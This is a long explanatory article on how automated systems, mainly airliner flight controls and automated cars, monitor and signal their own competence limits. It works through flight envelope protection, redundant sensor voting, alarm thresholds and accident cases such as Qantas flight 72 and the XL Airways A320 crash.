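# Automation that monitors and signals its own competence limits

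## What a competence monitor has to do

A competence monitor judges whether people can still rely on an automated system and signals when they cannot. Engineers have built such monitors into aircraft, satellite receivers, gearboxes and neural networks, mostly under other names. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a 1985 accident that shows the need for one. The outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot kept the aircraft stable by correcting more and more, until it had no correction left to apply. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

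The autopilot had reached its competence limit, the boundary of the conditions under which a system performs its task acceptably. Here the boundary was the largest imbalance the autopilot could correct. A monitor is a function that assesses whether another function, the monitored system, can currently be trusted. The operator is the person who receives the monitor's signal and can act on it, such as a pilot, driver, mechanic or software user. The 747 had a capable autopilot and a trained crew, but no device showed the crew how much of the autopilot's capacity the fault had used up.

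Many of the best-documented cases come from aviation, and some involve the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond it, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the wing stalls. Small vanes on the fuselage swing with the airflow to measure the angle, while probes measure air pressure. An air data unit converts these readings into airspeed, altitude and angle of attack for the pilots' displays and many automatic functions. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function that relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings.

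### Five questions

A monitor may answer any of the following five questions about whether a system is still competent. The questions require different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

1. Is the system inside its permitted range? A monitor can compare speed, load or temperature with stated limits. The 737 MAX aircraft were flying at an ordinary attitude when the false readings set off the nose-down commands, so the flight was in range and the input was wrong.

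2. Are its inputs valid? A sensor can report faithfully on something that nobody foresaw. During the Cold War a Soviet early-warning satellite registered sunlight on a rare high-altitude cloud formation above North Dakota, and the system took it for a missile launch, as *Human Says No*, a book about obedience to digital technology, recounts. The light was real. The case was unlike those for which the designers had prepared the system.

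3. Is its hardware healthy? *Behind Human Error*, a book on how accidents develop in complex systems, describes a nuclear plant in which a tube breaks inside a steam generator. Radiation on the far side of the break normally gives the fault away. If electric power fails just beforehand, however, the flow of water or air that carries the radiation to the detectors stops. The detectors may be in perfect order and still read nothing.

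4. Is this case like those the designers had in mind? Familiar work can still come out wrong. In 1985 the engineer David Woods quoted a complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits, which is the job such programs exist to do. The program finishes with five wires unconnected, and the human designer has to complete the layout without knowing why the program placed anything where it did. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, used the complaint to show how little help a machine's solution gives a person once it falls short.

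5. Is this answer right? A right answer can hide a sick machine. Norman quotes a captain's report from 1987 on an airliner that was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot turned the control wheel by the correct amount to keep the aircraft level, and the crew found the leak only after the imbalance had reached about 2,000 pounds.

A panel without warnings is therefore ambiguous. It means only that the monitors detected no problems in the conditions they were built to check, and the operator may not know which conditions those are.

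The fifth question is usually the hardest to answer while the system is running, even though answering it would seem to make the other four unnecessary. A monitor that could always tell a right answer from a wrong one could often do the task itself. Designers should look for exceptions, where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, counting the unconnected wires on a chip is far easier than routing them. Where no easier check exists, the answers to the other four questions provide indirect evidence about the fifth.

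### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Most monitors compute a score, such as the disagreement between two sensors, and signal when it passes a chosen threshold. A higher score suggests that the system is more likely to have crossed its competence limit. The monitor can fail to signal when the system has crossed its limit, which is a miss, or signal when it has not, which is a false alarm like the satellite's missile warning.

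Suppose that a monitor judges 1,000 cases, and that the system has crossed its limit in 100 of them. The same scores, cut at two different thresholds, might give these counts:

| Threshold | Monitor's output | Limit crossed (100 cases) | Limit not crossed (900 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Signal | 90 correct warnings | 180 false alarms |
| Low | Silence | 10 misses | 720 correct silences |
| High | Signal | 60 correct warnings | 18 false alarms |
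| High | Silence | 40 misses | 882 correct silences |

Raising the threshold removes 162 false alarms and adds 30 misses. This trades one kind of error for the other without making the monitor itself better or worse. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is and on the base rate, which is how often the system actually crosses its limit. If that happens rarely, even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false.

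Researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare monitors without first fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases falsely flagged as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

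The table has enough data for a rough estimate of the AUROC. It contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one bad case and one good case. The two thresholds sort the cases into three bands: 60 bad and 18 good cases above the high threshold, 30 bad and 162 good between the two, and 10 bad and 720 good below the low one. Each bad case in the top band outranks the 882 good cases in the lower bands and ties with the 18 in its own. Counting a tie as half a win, that makes 891 wins. Each bad case in the middle band gets 801 wins, and each in the bottom band gets 360. The total is 60 × 891 + 30 × 801 + 10 × 360 = 81,090 out of 90,000, an AUROC of about 0.90.

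That figure is the same for both halves of the table, although an operator would experience them very differently. A high AUROC shows only that a good threshold may exist, whether or not anyone has chosen it.

Woods drew the same distinction for people who must evaluate a machine's advice. Sensitivity measures how well they tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion measures how much evidence they need before they accept or reject a solution. The two interact when a machine alerts a person who then investigates. Woods reports mathematical analyses in which the person and machine together did better or worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion and on the person's workload and monitoring habits. The value of an alert fell quickly when the machine was biased towards or against signalling, even if its sensitivity was good. On this view,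 an alert is evidence that the operator has to weigh, and a threshold that looks best for the monitor alone may be a poor one for the monitor and operator together.

### Where the demand came from

For a long time the monitor was a person. Designers automated what they could and asked the operator to watch. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this arrangement tends to defeat itself. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates the tasks a machine can do and leaves the operator whatever nobody could work out how to automate, including the abnormal cases. The operator has to handle these with faded manual skill, little recent practice in thinking about the process, and no current picture of its state. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

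Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the source, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more variables. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for.

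Bainbridge also described the mechanism behind the China Airlines dive two years before it happened. An automatic controller counteracts any change in the variables it controls, so it can hide a developing fault until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also monitor the variables for unusual movement, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge thought machines should not copy the gradual loss of performance that others counted among the strengths of human workers, because it makes failure harder to spot.

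Taken literally, that advice could make an autopilot disengage at the first sign of an engine fault. The failure would be obvious, but the crew would have to deal with a problem that the autopilot could have held in check for some time. Norman proposes instead that the automation keep compensating and report that it is compensating more than usual. He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of to the autopilot. A first officer who had to correct more and more would probably say so, and the captain would start looking for the reason. Something similar happened in the fuel-leak case, when the flight engineer mentioned a gauge reading that made no sense to the crew member, and the remark led the captain to the leak.

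Norman concluded that the fault lay in missing feedback, not in automation as such. A third case supports this, because it involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain hardly ever answered the first officer's calls anyway, so his silence gave no warning. In all three cases the information was technically available. The autopilots moved the same control wheels that the pilots used, and an attentive pilot could have seen them turn, so making a quantity visible is evidently not enough. Norman also criticised the usual remedy, a separate alarm with a single threshold on every instrument, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to present continual feedback well. Three accident histories and a thought experiment show that a skilful controller can conceal that it is nearing its limit, but they cannot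 show how often a timely remark would have changed the outcome.

Better evidence on how crews discover trouble came from a series of studies that combined simulator sessions, surveys of pilots and incident reports. Woods and Sarter (1998) summarized them in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describing cockpit automation as strong but sometimes silent. It could act without an immediate instruction and even change its own mode of operation, while giving weak feedback on what it was doing or would do next. Crews who had misunderstood it generally found out when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, rather than from the displays. By then they might have too little time to recover. Most of these breakdowns had no serious consequence, which Woods and Sarter credit largely to the crews' expertise,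 but a few contributed to accidents.

This happened in diagnosis as well as in control. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who worked with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. In this kind of design, the program runs the diagnosis through a series of questions, and the person supplies the data to answer them. Its builders assume that the program can solve the problem alone if the data are correct. *Behind Human Error* summarizes the finding that this form of cooperation was very brittle once complicating factors appeared. When there are novel situations, special conditions, slips in following an instruction or bugs in the program, somebody has to detect the error and recover from it. The program could not detect that it was off track, and the design gave the technician little part in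 the reasoning and so little basis for noticing.

The same design makes the practitioner responsible for the outcome while the machine controls how the problem gets solved. The practitioner is at fault afterwards for either overriding good advice or following bad advice. Woods noted in 1985 that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to recognize a case beyond the machine's abilities. A monitor that marked doubtful cases would make it easier to decide whether to follow the machine's advice, provided the marks were reliable.

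That proviso is serious. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, trace brittleness to the designer's inability to anticipate every scenario that could arise in use. A monitor that checks only for problems the designer anticipated has the same gap as the system it monitors. The concern has persisted since the expert systems of the 1980s. In a presentation on AI agents, Woods (2025) returned to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly on a model of the world that no longer matches the real one. Woods adds that the more capable such software is, the larger the consequences when it misbehaves.

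### Two tests

A monitor therefore has to recognize the automation's limit with few misses or false alarms, and signal it early enough for a useful response. The crew of the 747 learned that the autopilot could no longer cope only when the aircraft rolled.

Recognizing a problem can use up the time needed to correct it. United Airlines once had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches. According to the accident report that Norman quotes, the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

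How much time is enough depends on the process as well as the person. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown when the operator can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-rehearsed responses may give the operator more time. When a failure develops within a few seconds, warning a human is no use, and the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises them not to build the process.

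## Setting fixed limits, from flight envelopes to permitted driving conditions

The simplest competence monitor compares a measured quantity with a limit set in advance. It needs no model of the task, and an engineer can test it by feeding in values on either side of the limit. Choosing which quantities to limit, and where to set the limits, is the difficult part.

Aircraft designers call the resulting set of limits the flight envelope. It covers the speeds, angles of attack, attitudes and load factors at which an aircraft can fly without stalling, breaking or going out of control. The load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, which is 1 g in straight and level flight and 2 g in a level turn banked at 60 degrees.

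Test pilots find some of these limits by flying up to them. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how they do this for angle of attack. On a large aircraft at high altitude with its flaps in, a rising angle of attack makes the airframe shake harder until the shaking deters the crew from going further. That point defines the limit, which therefore includes a human judgement about how much shaking is too much. The limit falls as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises, so the testers have to find it at a series of Mach numbers and the result is a curve.

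### Protection in normal law

The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, was the first airliner with full flight envelope protection. It is fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A rule called a control law determines how the aircraft responds to the stick. Under the usual control law, called normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, and releasing it keeps the aircraft at 1 g.

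As an A320 slows while the pilot tries to hold altitude, its wing needs a steadily larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, and the aircraft passes a series of thresholds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) describes most of them in its report on US Airways flight 1549.

1. *Lowest selectable speed.* This speed leaves a margin above the stall. An amber strip on the pilot's speed scale begins here, but the controls behave as before.
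2. *Alpha protection.* A black and amber strip begins. The stick now commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and an engaged autopilot disconnects. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the angle returns to this threshold and stays there.
3. *Alpha floor.* The automatic thrust system commands full go-around thrust, wherever the pilot has set the levers.
4. *Alpha max.* A red strip begins. This is the largest angle the pilot can reach with the stick fully back, and it lies just short of the stall.

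Between alpha protection and alpha max the angle is proportional to the stick's position. If *s* is the fraction of its backward travel, from 0 to 1, the commanded angle is

α = α_prot + *s* × (α_max − α_prot).

If the thresholds were 10 and 14 degrees, for example, pulling the stick halfway back would command 12 degrees. Once the stick was fully back, pulling harder would not increase the commanded angle.

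Normal law also limits four other quantities:

| Quantity | Limit on the A320 | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g, or 0 to 2 g with slats extended | The computers cap the pilot's command |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° at low speed), 15° nose down | The nose goes no further |
| Bank | 67° | The roll stops; on release of the stick the bank returns to 33° |
| Speed | 350 knots or Mach 0.82 | The nose rises; the pilot's power to lower it fades to zero about 16 knots or Mach 0.04 higher |

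According to Airbus (2023), the load limit protects the structure and the bank limit keeps the aircraft from becoming inverted. The computers enforce both limits without crew action.

The coloured strips continuously show the crew how much margin remains before the limit, which is close to the continual feedback that Norman wanted. When the flaps are well extended, a spoken warning, "SPEED SPEED SPEED", also repeats every five seconds if the aircraft has too little energy to stop descending without more thrust.

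Flight 1549 tested these functions in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines and the crew landed on the Hudson River. The low-energy warning never sounded; terrain alerts take priority over it, and those went off repeatedly during the descent. According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, alpha protection limited the flare, the final raising of the nose before touchdown. The NTSB notes that features of normal law can weaken the pilot's nose-up command before the aircraft reaches alpha max. But the captain was also able to hold the stick fully back a few feet above the water with no risk of a stall.

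### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus limits are hard, meaning that in normal law a pilot cannot exceed them with any amount of force on the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its fly-by-wire 777. As a pilot approaches the edge of the envelope, motors push back against the control column with increasing force. This resistance signals that the command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed the limit.

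The argument for a hard limit is that it lets pilots react faster. A pilot with seconds to avoid a hillside cannot search for the edge of a stall by feel, and few airline pilots have ever flown at 2.5 g. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) therefore advises crews in such an emergency to pull the stick fully back "without any limitation" and rely on alpha protection. On this view, the limit allows the pilot to use the aircraft's full performance.

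Advocates of soft limits argue that the designer may not have foreseen the emergency. They cite the China Airlines dive of 1985, when the crew loaded their 747 to an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice its design limit, to pull out. The crew damaged the tail but survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented them from pulling that hard. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it level despite the failed engine.

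The reply addresses that accident, but not upsets that begin in other ways. When an Airbus is already far outside the envelope, for instance banked beyond 125 degrees or pitched more than 50 degrees nose up, a separate abnormal attitude law takes over and most protections no longer apply. Load factor protection remains, however, according to *Abnormal Attitudes Law* on the pilot's blog The Wise Pilot, so the objection about the 5.5 g pull still stands. The two sides assume different answers to whether the designer or the pilot will more often be wrong at the edge of the envelope, and one dive is not enough evidence to show which side is right.

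### When the protections switch off

Enforcing a hard limit requires a trustworthy measurement, so the A320's computers check the ones they receive. Three air data units measure airspeed and angle of attack independently. If one value disagrees with the other two, the computers discard it. If all three differ, the computers cannot determine which is right, and they switch from normal law to alternate law. This is a limited form of self-assessment, in which the system stops enforcing a boundary when it can no longer determine where the aircraft is in relation to it.

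The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* describes how the remaining protection depends on what failed. When the angle of attack readings disagree, the aircraft keeps its load factor protection and some resistance to flying too fast or too slowly. When the airspeed readings disagree, it keeps only load factor protection. In both cases, a stall warning replaces the function that prevented stalls. Lowering the landing gear then switches the aircraft to direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly and the pilots must trim by hand. Some other failures lead to direct law immediately.

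The crew gets a caution light and an amber message naming the new control law. On the flight display, amber crosses replace the green marks that show the protections, and the speed scale shows a stall warning speed instead of the protection strips.

From then on the pilots have to keep the aircraft inside the envelope themselves. Pulling the stick fully back, which is the right response to a terrain alert in normal law, can now stall the aircraft. In 2009 the crew of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, stalled the aircraft in alternate law after ice blocked the airspeed probes, and everyone aboard died. Airbus tells crews to start the stall recovery procedure immediately at any stall warning, because the aircraft may have left normal law.

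Pilots may also have to make a diagnosis that the computers could not make. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2012) describes an A319 crew who compared their airspeeds and altitude with satellite navigation data, concluded that only one air data unit was reliable, and switched off the other two, which put the aircraft in alternate law. AAIB (2013) reports that the commander of an A321, also in alternate law, consulted the manuals to check his understanding of a direct-law landing because such landings are rare. Bainbridge's irony applies here because the pilots take over in a mode they have hardly ever flown.

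Alerting the crew to the change is not always enough. Near Perth in September 2015, water in probes with blocked drain holes corrupted all three airspeed readings on a Virgin Australia Regional A320. The computers detected the error and the autopilot disconnected. An alert that the air data disagreed appeared, but higher-priority engine alerts pushed it off the seven-line message area. By the time the busy crew reached it, the three airspeeds matched again. Under the procedure, matching airspeeds meant that the angle-of-attack readings must be the problem and that false stall warnings were a risk. So when a stall warning sounded for six seconds on the approach, the crew disregarded it. The ATSB found that the angle-of-attack readings had been correct and the warning was real. Airbus undertook to give the disagreement alert priority and to remove the remark about false stall warnings.

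The same difficulty arose more recently, on 6 July 2026, when an air data unit failed on British Airways flight 919, an A320 from Düsseldorf, during its approach to London Heathrow and set off a stall warning. The crew flew in alternate law and declared a PAN, the urgency call one step below a mayday. They entered a holding pattern, then made another approach. At 3,000 feet a second stall warning occurred, with what the AAIB calls a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre" (quoted in de Vries, 2026, *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings*). The crew upgraded the call to a mayday and landed with no injuries or damage.

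The investigators classified the event as a serious incident, but as of early August 2026 they had not published a cause. They have not said that the aircraft stalled, and The News International's *British Airways Heathrow flight under investigation after mayday call* (2026) reports that they have not concluded that pilot error was to blame. The press figures for the height lost come from sources other than the investigators.

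The inquiry may explain why the aircraft was in alternate law. The AAIB's summary mentions only one failed unit, and an A320 normally stays in normal law after a single sensor failure, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, part of the documentation for the FlyByWire flight simulator project.

Another question is whether the second warning was genuine. In *A British Airways A320 Lost 800 Feet Over London on July 6*, from an airline pilot's newsletter, Pilot Nick (2026) argues that the crew had seconds to decide, because the stall warning depends on the same suspect speed reading. That claim about the stall warning is probably too general. At Perth, the airspeeds were wrong, but the angle of attack was right, and so was the stall warning. How far to believe a stall warning depends on which measurement has failed, and the AAIB has not said which one failed on flight 919. Under Airbus's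 rule, the crew don't have to settle that question, but they will make some unnecessary recoveries, each of which loses height when there is little to spare at 3,000 feet.

### Permitted driving conditions

For automated vehicles, the counterpart to the flight envelope is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend the automation to work. These conditions cover road types, areas, speeds, weather, times of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. For example, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping at first allowed such systems to operate only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

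Aircraft and cars can cross their limits for different reasons. An A320 leaves its flight envelope mostly because of what somebody does with the controls, so computers that restrict the controls can usually keep it inside. An automated car can keep its speed below a limit, but fog can still take it outside its permitted driving conditions. The automation must then either stop the car safely or hand over to a driver, who needs time to take over.

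In either case the vehicle must first detect that it is at the boundary, and some conditions are much easier to detect than others:

| Condition | What the vehicle can measure | Where the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | Wheel rotation, satellite positioning | Rarely |
| Daylight | Light sensor | Rarely |
| Type of road, permitted area | Position on a stored map | The road has changed since the survey |
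| Rain, fog | Windscreen sensor, loss of contrast in camera images | Weather further ahead |
| Grip of the road surface | Tyre slip while braking or accelerating | Any surface the tyres have not reached |
| A person about to step out from behind a van | Nothing, until the person appears | Always |

The last two rows describe limits that a designer can specify but a vehicle cannot monitor. For example, if the permitted conditions exclude ice and the only relevant sensor is a thermometer, the monitor cannot distinguish a wet road at 2 °C from one at the same temperature with ice left over from the night. The reading is the same on both roads, so any rule based on it gives the same output on both and is wrong on one of them. If the car makes 1,000 trips at 2 °C and meets ice on 20, a monitor that stays silent at that temperature misses all 20, while one that signals gives 980 false alarms.

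Designers can add a sensor that distinguishes the two roads. They can instead set a stricter limit that the vehicle can measure, such as no automated driving below 4 °C, and accept that the system will be unavailable on many days without ice. Or they can rely on people outside the vehicle, such as control room staff who watch road reports and suspend the service. Writing only "no ice" in the manual leaves the monitoring to the driver, who may be no better able to see the ice.

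### What a written limit leaves out

Even with perfect sensors, a list of limits covers only the quantities somebody thought to include. On the China Airlines 747, a limit based on how much more correction the autopilot could apply would have been easy to check, but nobody had included one.

A list of fixed limits can also miss unsafe combinations of conditions. A car may be allowed to drive at 110 km/h and in rain, yet be unable to stop in time when it does both on worn tyres. Designers can make one limit depend on another quantity, as Airbus does when it lowers the permitted angle of attack at higher Mach numbers. But they must first know about the interaction, and each dependency they add requires more testing.

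The system also applies the limit to the sensor reading, which may differ from what the aircraft or car is really doing. If the computers accept a falsely high angle-of-attack reading, they can push the nose down, as happened on the two 737 MAX aircraft. Where the limit is hard, the pilot cannot override that command by pulling harder on the stick.

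## Voting among redundant sensors, and the failures they share

The usual safeguard against a false reading is another sensor that measures the same quantity. The automatic function on the 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, so it had nothing to compare the reading with. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but not which sensor is wrong. With three, the computers can outvote a sensor that differs from the other two, as they do on the A320.

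Voting compares the readings of redundant sensors. It needs no model of the aircraft, and it can catch any fault that makes one sensor differ enough from the rest. But it tests only whether the sensors agree, and agreement is good evidence of a correct reading only if sensors rarely go wrong in the same way at the same time.

### Median, tolerance and persistence

The simplest vote among three sensors is median selection, which takes the middle reading. If three vanes read 2.2, 2.4 and 50 degrees, their mean is 18.2 but their median is 2.4. If only one sensor is faulty, the median always stays within the range of the two healthy readings.

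Alternatively, the computer can discard any reading that differs from the median by more than a set tolerance and average the rest, which gives 2.3 degrees here. Averaging reduces noise more than taking the median does. If the sensors' random errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of three has a typical error 58% as large as a single sensor's, against 67% for the median. But a faulty sensor still affects the average until it crosses the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, a sensor that has drifted 2.9 degrees too high raises the average by almost 1 degree. Once it drifts past 3, the computer discards its reading and the output jumps back.

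The tolerance has to allow for harmless differences. Air flows differently around the two sides of an aircraft's nose, and a computer may sample its sensors at slightly different moments. Designers therefore also set a persistence time, which is how long a disagreement must last before it counts.

On the Boeing 737-800, a message appears on both pilots' displays when the left and right airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds, according to *Incidents to the Boeing 737-800 registered F-GZHO operated by Transavia France* (2020), a report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA. The report also gives thresholds of 10 degrees for 10 seconds for angle of attack and 200 feet for 5 seconds for altitude.

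A longer persistence time reduces false alarms. Suppose that harmless disagreements last 2 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed durations. Raising the persistence time from 5 to 10 seconds would cut the share that trigger false alarms from about 8% (e^−2.5) to 0.7% (e^−5). But a real fault could affect the aircraft for 5 more seconds before the crew got a message. If the timer restarts whenever the readings agree, a fault that comes and goes might never produce a message.

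The Transavia aircraft had a fault that stayed below these settings for years. A sticky substance inside the right angle-of-attack sensor was blocking one of the two devices that convert the vane's position into an electrical signal. Flight data from March 2015, weeks after delivery, show the right sensor's values moving in steps while the left sensor's varied freely. The steps grew longer, but the first alerts came only in February 2018. BEA thinks the difference between the signals the aircraft compared had probably been too small to trigger an alert until then.

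When the airspeed message did appear, during take-off from Norwich, the crew checked a third instrument, the standby airspeed indicator. It matched the left display, so they distrusted the right one. Technicians found nothing wrong overnight. The next morning another crew took off with 173 passengers, got the same alerts and returned to Paris. On that take-off the instructor had already noticed a 10-knot difference between the two displays at about the time the message appeared.

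Both crews received messages about airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, all caused by the one bad angle-of-attack sensor. The air data unit uses angle of attack to correct the air pressure from which it calculates speed and altitude, so all three alerts can be evidence of the same fault.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The other two units worked normally throughout, so a vote should have easily rejected the spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the failure to the way the flight control computers processed angle of attack.

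1. They compared the values from all three units. If these agreed, the computers averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and limited how quickly the result could change. They used unit 3 only for comparison.
2. If the value from unit 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the deviation lasted longer than 1 second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
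4. After the 1.2 seconds, they treated the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid and used their average at once, without limiting the change.

This procedure could handle a single short spike, which would be over before the hold ended. It could also handle a permanent failure, because the computers would reject the unit after one second. It could not handle two short spikes if the second was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first. Neither lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, and the second arrived just as they were accepting new values without a check.

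Airbus reproduced the result in simulation. Unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, which average to about 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the computers act to prevent a stall. A spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold was enough to produce this result. Once the spike ended, the limit on how fast the value could change, which normally suppressed spikes, slowed the return to the correct angle.

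Two functions responded to the false angle. The stall protection moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 4 degrees, and a correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not affect the aircraft's pitch with the sidestick.

The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less violently, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

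Spare computers did not prevent the second pitch-down. Each flight control computer has one channel that commands the control surfaces and another that checks it. During the first pitch-down, the two channels of computer 1 sampled the spike at slightly different times and calculated different elevator positions. Control passed to other computers, but these processed angle of attack in the same way, and computer 2 was controlling the elevators when the nose went down again.

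A median of the three readings, recalculated at every sample, would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees, because two of the three units were right. Averaging helps when the two vanes sit on opposite sides of the nose, because air arriving from one side tends to raise one reading and lower the other. The weakness was that, immediately after the hold, the computers used the average without first repeating the comparison.

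The ATSB found no other case in which this flaw had changed an aircraft's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. One event in that time is a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours. The certification rules classed a failure with such effects as hazardous and allowed at most one per 10 million hours, and the ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the permitted range. With only one event, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2 per 10 million hours, so the true rate could have been on either side of the limit.

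Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had all failed to reveal the problem. The unit's built-in tests could not detect this kind of fault either. Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit, then redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another pitch-down.

### Two vanes frozen in agreement

The Qantas computers failed to use a correct majority, but seven weeks later, on 27 November 2008, the majority was wrong on an A320 that flew from Perpignan in southern France. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the flight was meant to check its systems.

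Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered sensors 1 and 2. The vanes are heated, but the inside of the sensor body is not, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. At about 32,000 feet the water froze and locked both vanes. The BEA accident report, which the aviation writer James Albright quotes, gives their final positions as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both angles were plausible for cruising flight, and they differed by only 0.4 degrees. Sensor 3 still worked, but the two frozen sensors now outnumbered it.

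Nothing warned the crew directly. *Loss of control related to angle of attack*, a paper by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), notes that most large aircraft do not show crews the angle of attack itself, only limits derived from it, such as the strips on the A320's speed scale. The crew did not notice a message on the flight management system's screen telling them to check the aircraft's weight. The message appeared because one computer had calculated the weight from the angle of attack, another had calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used, and the results no longer matched.

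The speed scale was also misleading. Albright's extracts say that the displayed limit speeds were too low and stayed in proportion to the aircraft's own speed. The physics of lift explains why. In steady flight, lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift, multiplied by the square of the speed. The speed at which the aircraft will reach a limiting angle is therefore

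V_limit = V × √(α / α_limit),

where V is the present speed and α the present angle. Normally α rises as V falls, and V_limit stays about the same. If α is stuck at a third of the limit, V_limit is always 58% of the present speed. It would read 116 knots at 200 knots and 70 knots at 120, so the aircraft could never slow down to it.

The crew then set out to demonstrate the stall protection, which meant slowing the aircraft until the protection activated. Air New Zealand had taken the check from a manual that calls for an altitude of at least 10,000 feet. The crew should first hold a steady speed, record all three angles of attack and compare them with the aircraft's attitude, according to the BEA description that NigelOnDraft and vilas (2015) quote on a pilots' forum. That comparison might have exposed the frozen vanes. But this crew had no test-flight training and were improvising around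 air traffic control constraints. They levelled off at about 3,000 feet without reviewing the minimum speeds.

The protection never activated. At 99 knots sensor 3 set off the stall warning, and the captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail fully nose-up, and it stayed there after the computers dropped into direct law. Nobody acted on the displayed message to trim by hand. With full thrust also pushing the nose up, the aircraft pitched up to 57 degrees, stalled again and fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people aboard.

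On 5 November 2014, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa A321, which Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* identifies as flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, vanes 1 and 2 froze during the climb, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, and gave the computers an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees.

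That angle was harmless when the vanes froze, but the threshold for stall protection falls as the Mach number rises, and the aircraft kept accelerating. By Mach 0.675 the threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The protection had not yet acted because, with the autopilot engaged, it takes over only when the reading is 1 degree above the threshold. The pilots saw the protection strip climbing unusually fast on the speed scale. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose a little, the protection activated and pushed the nose down much further.

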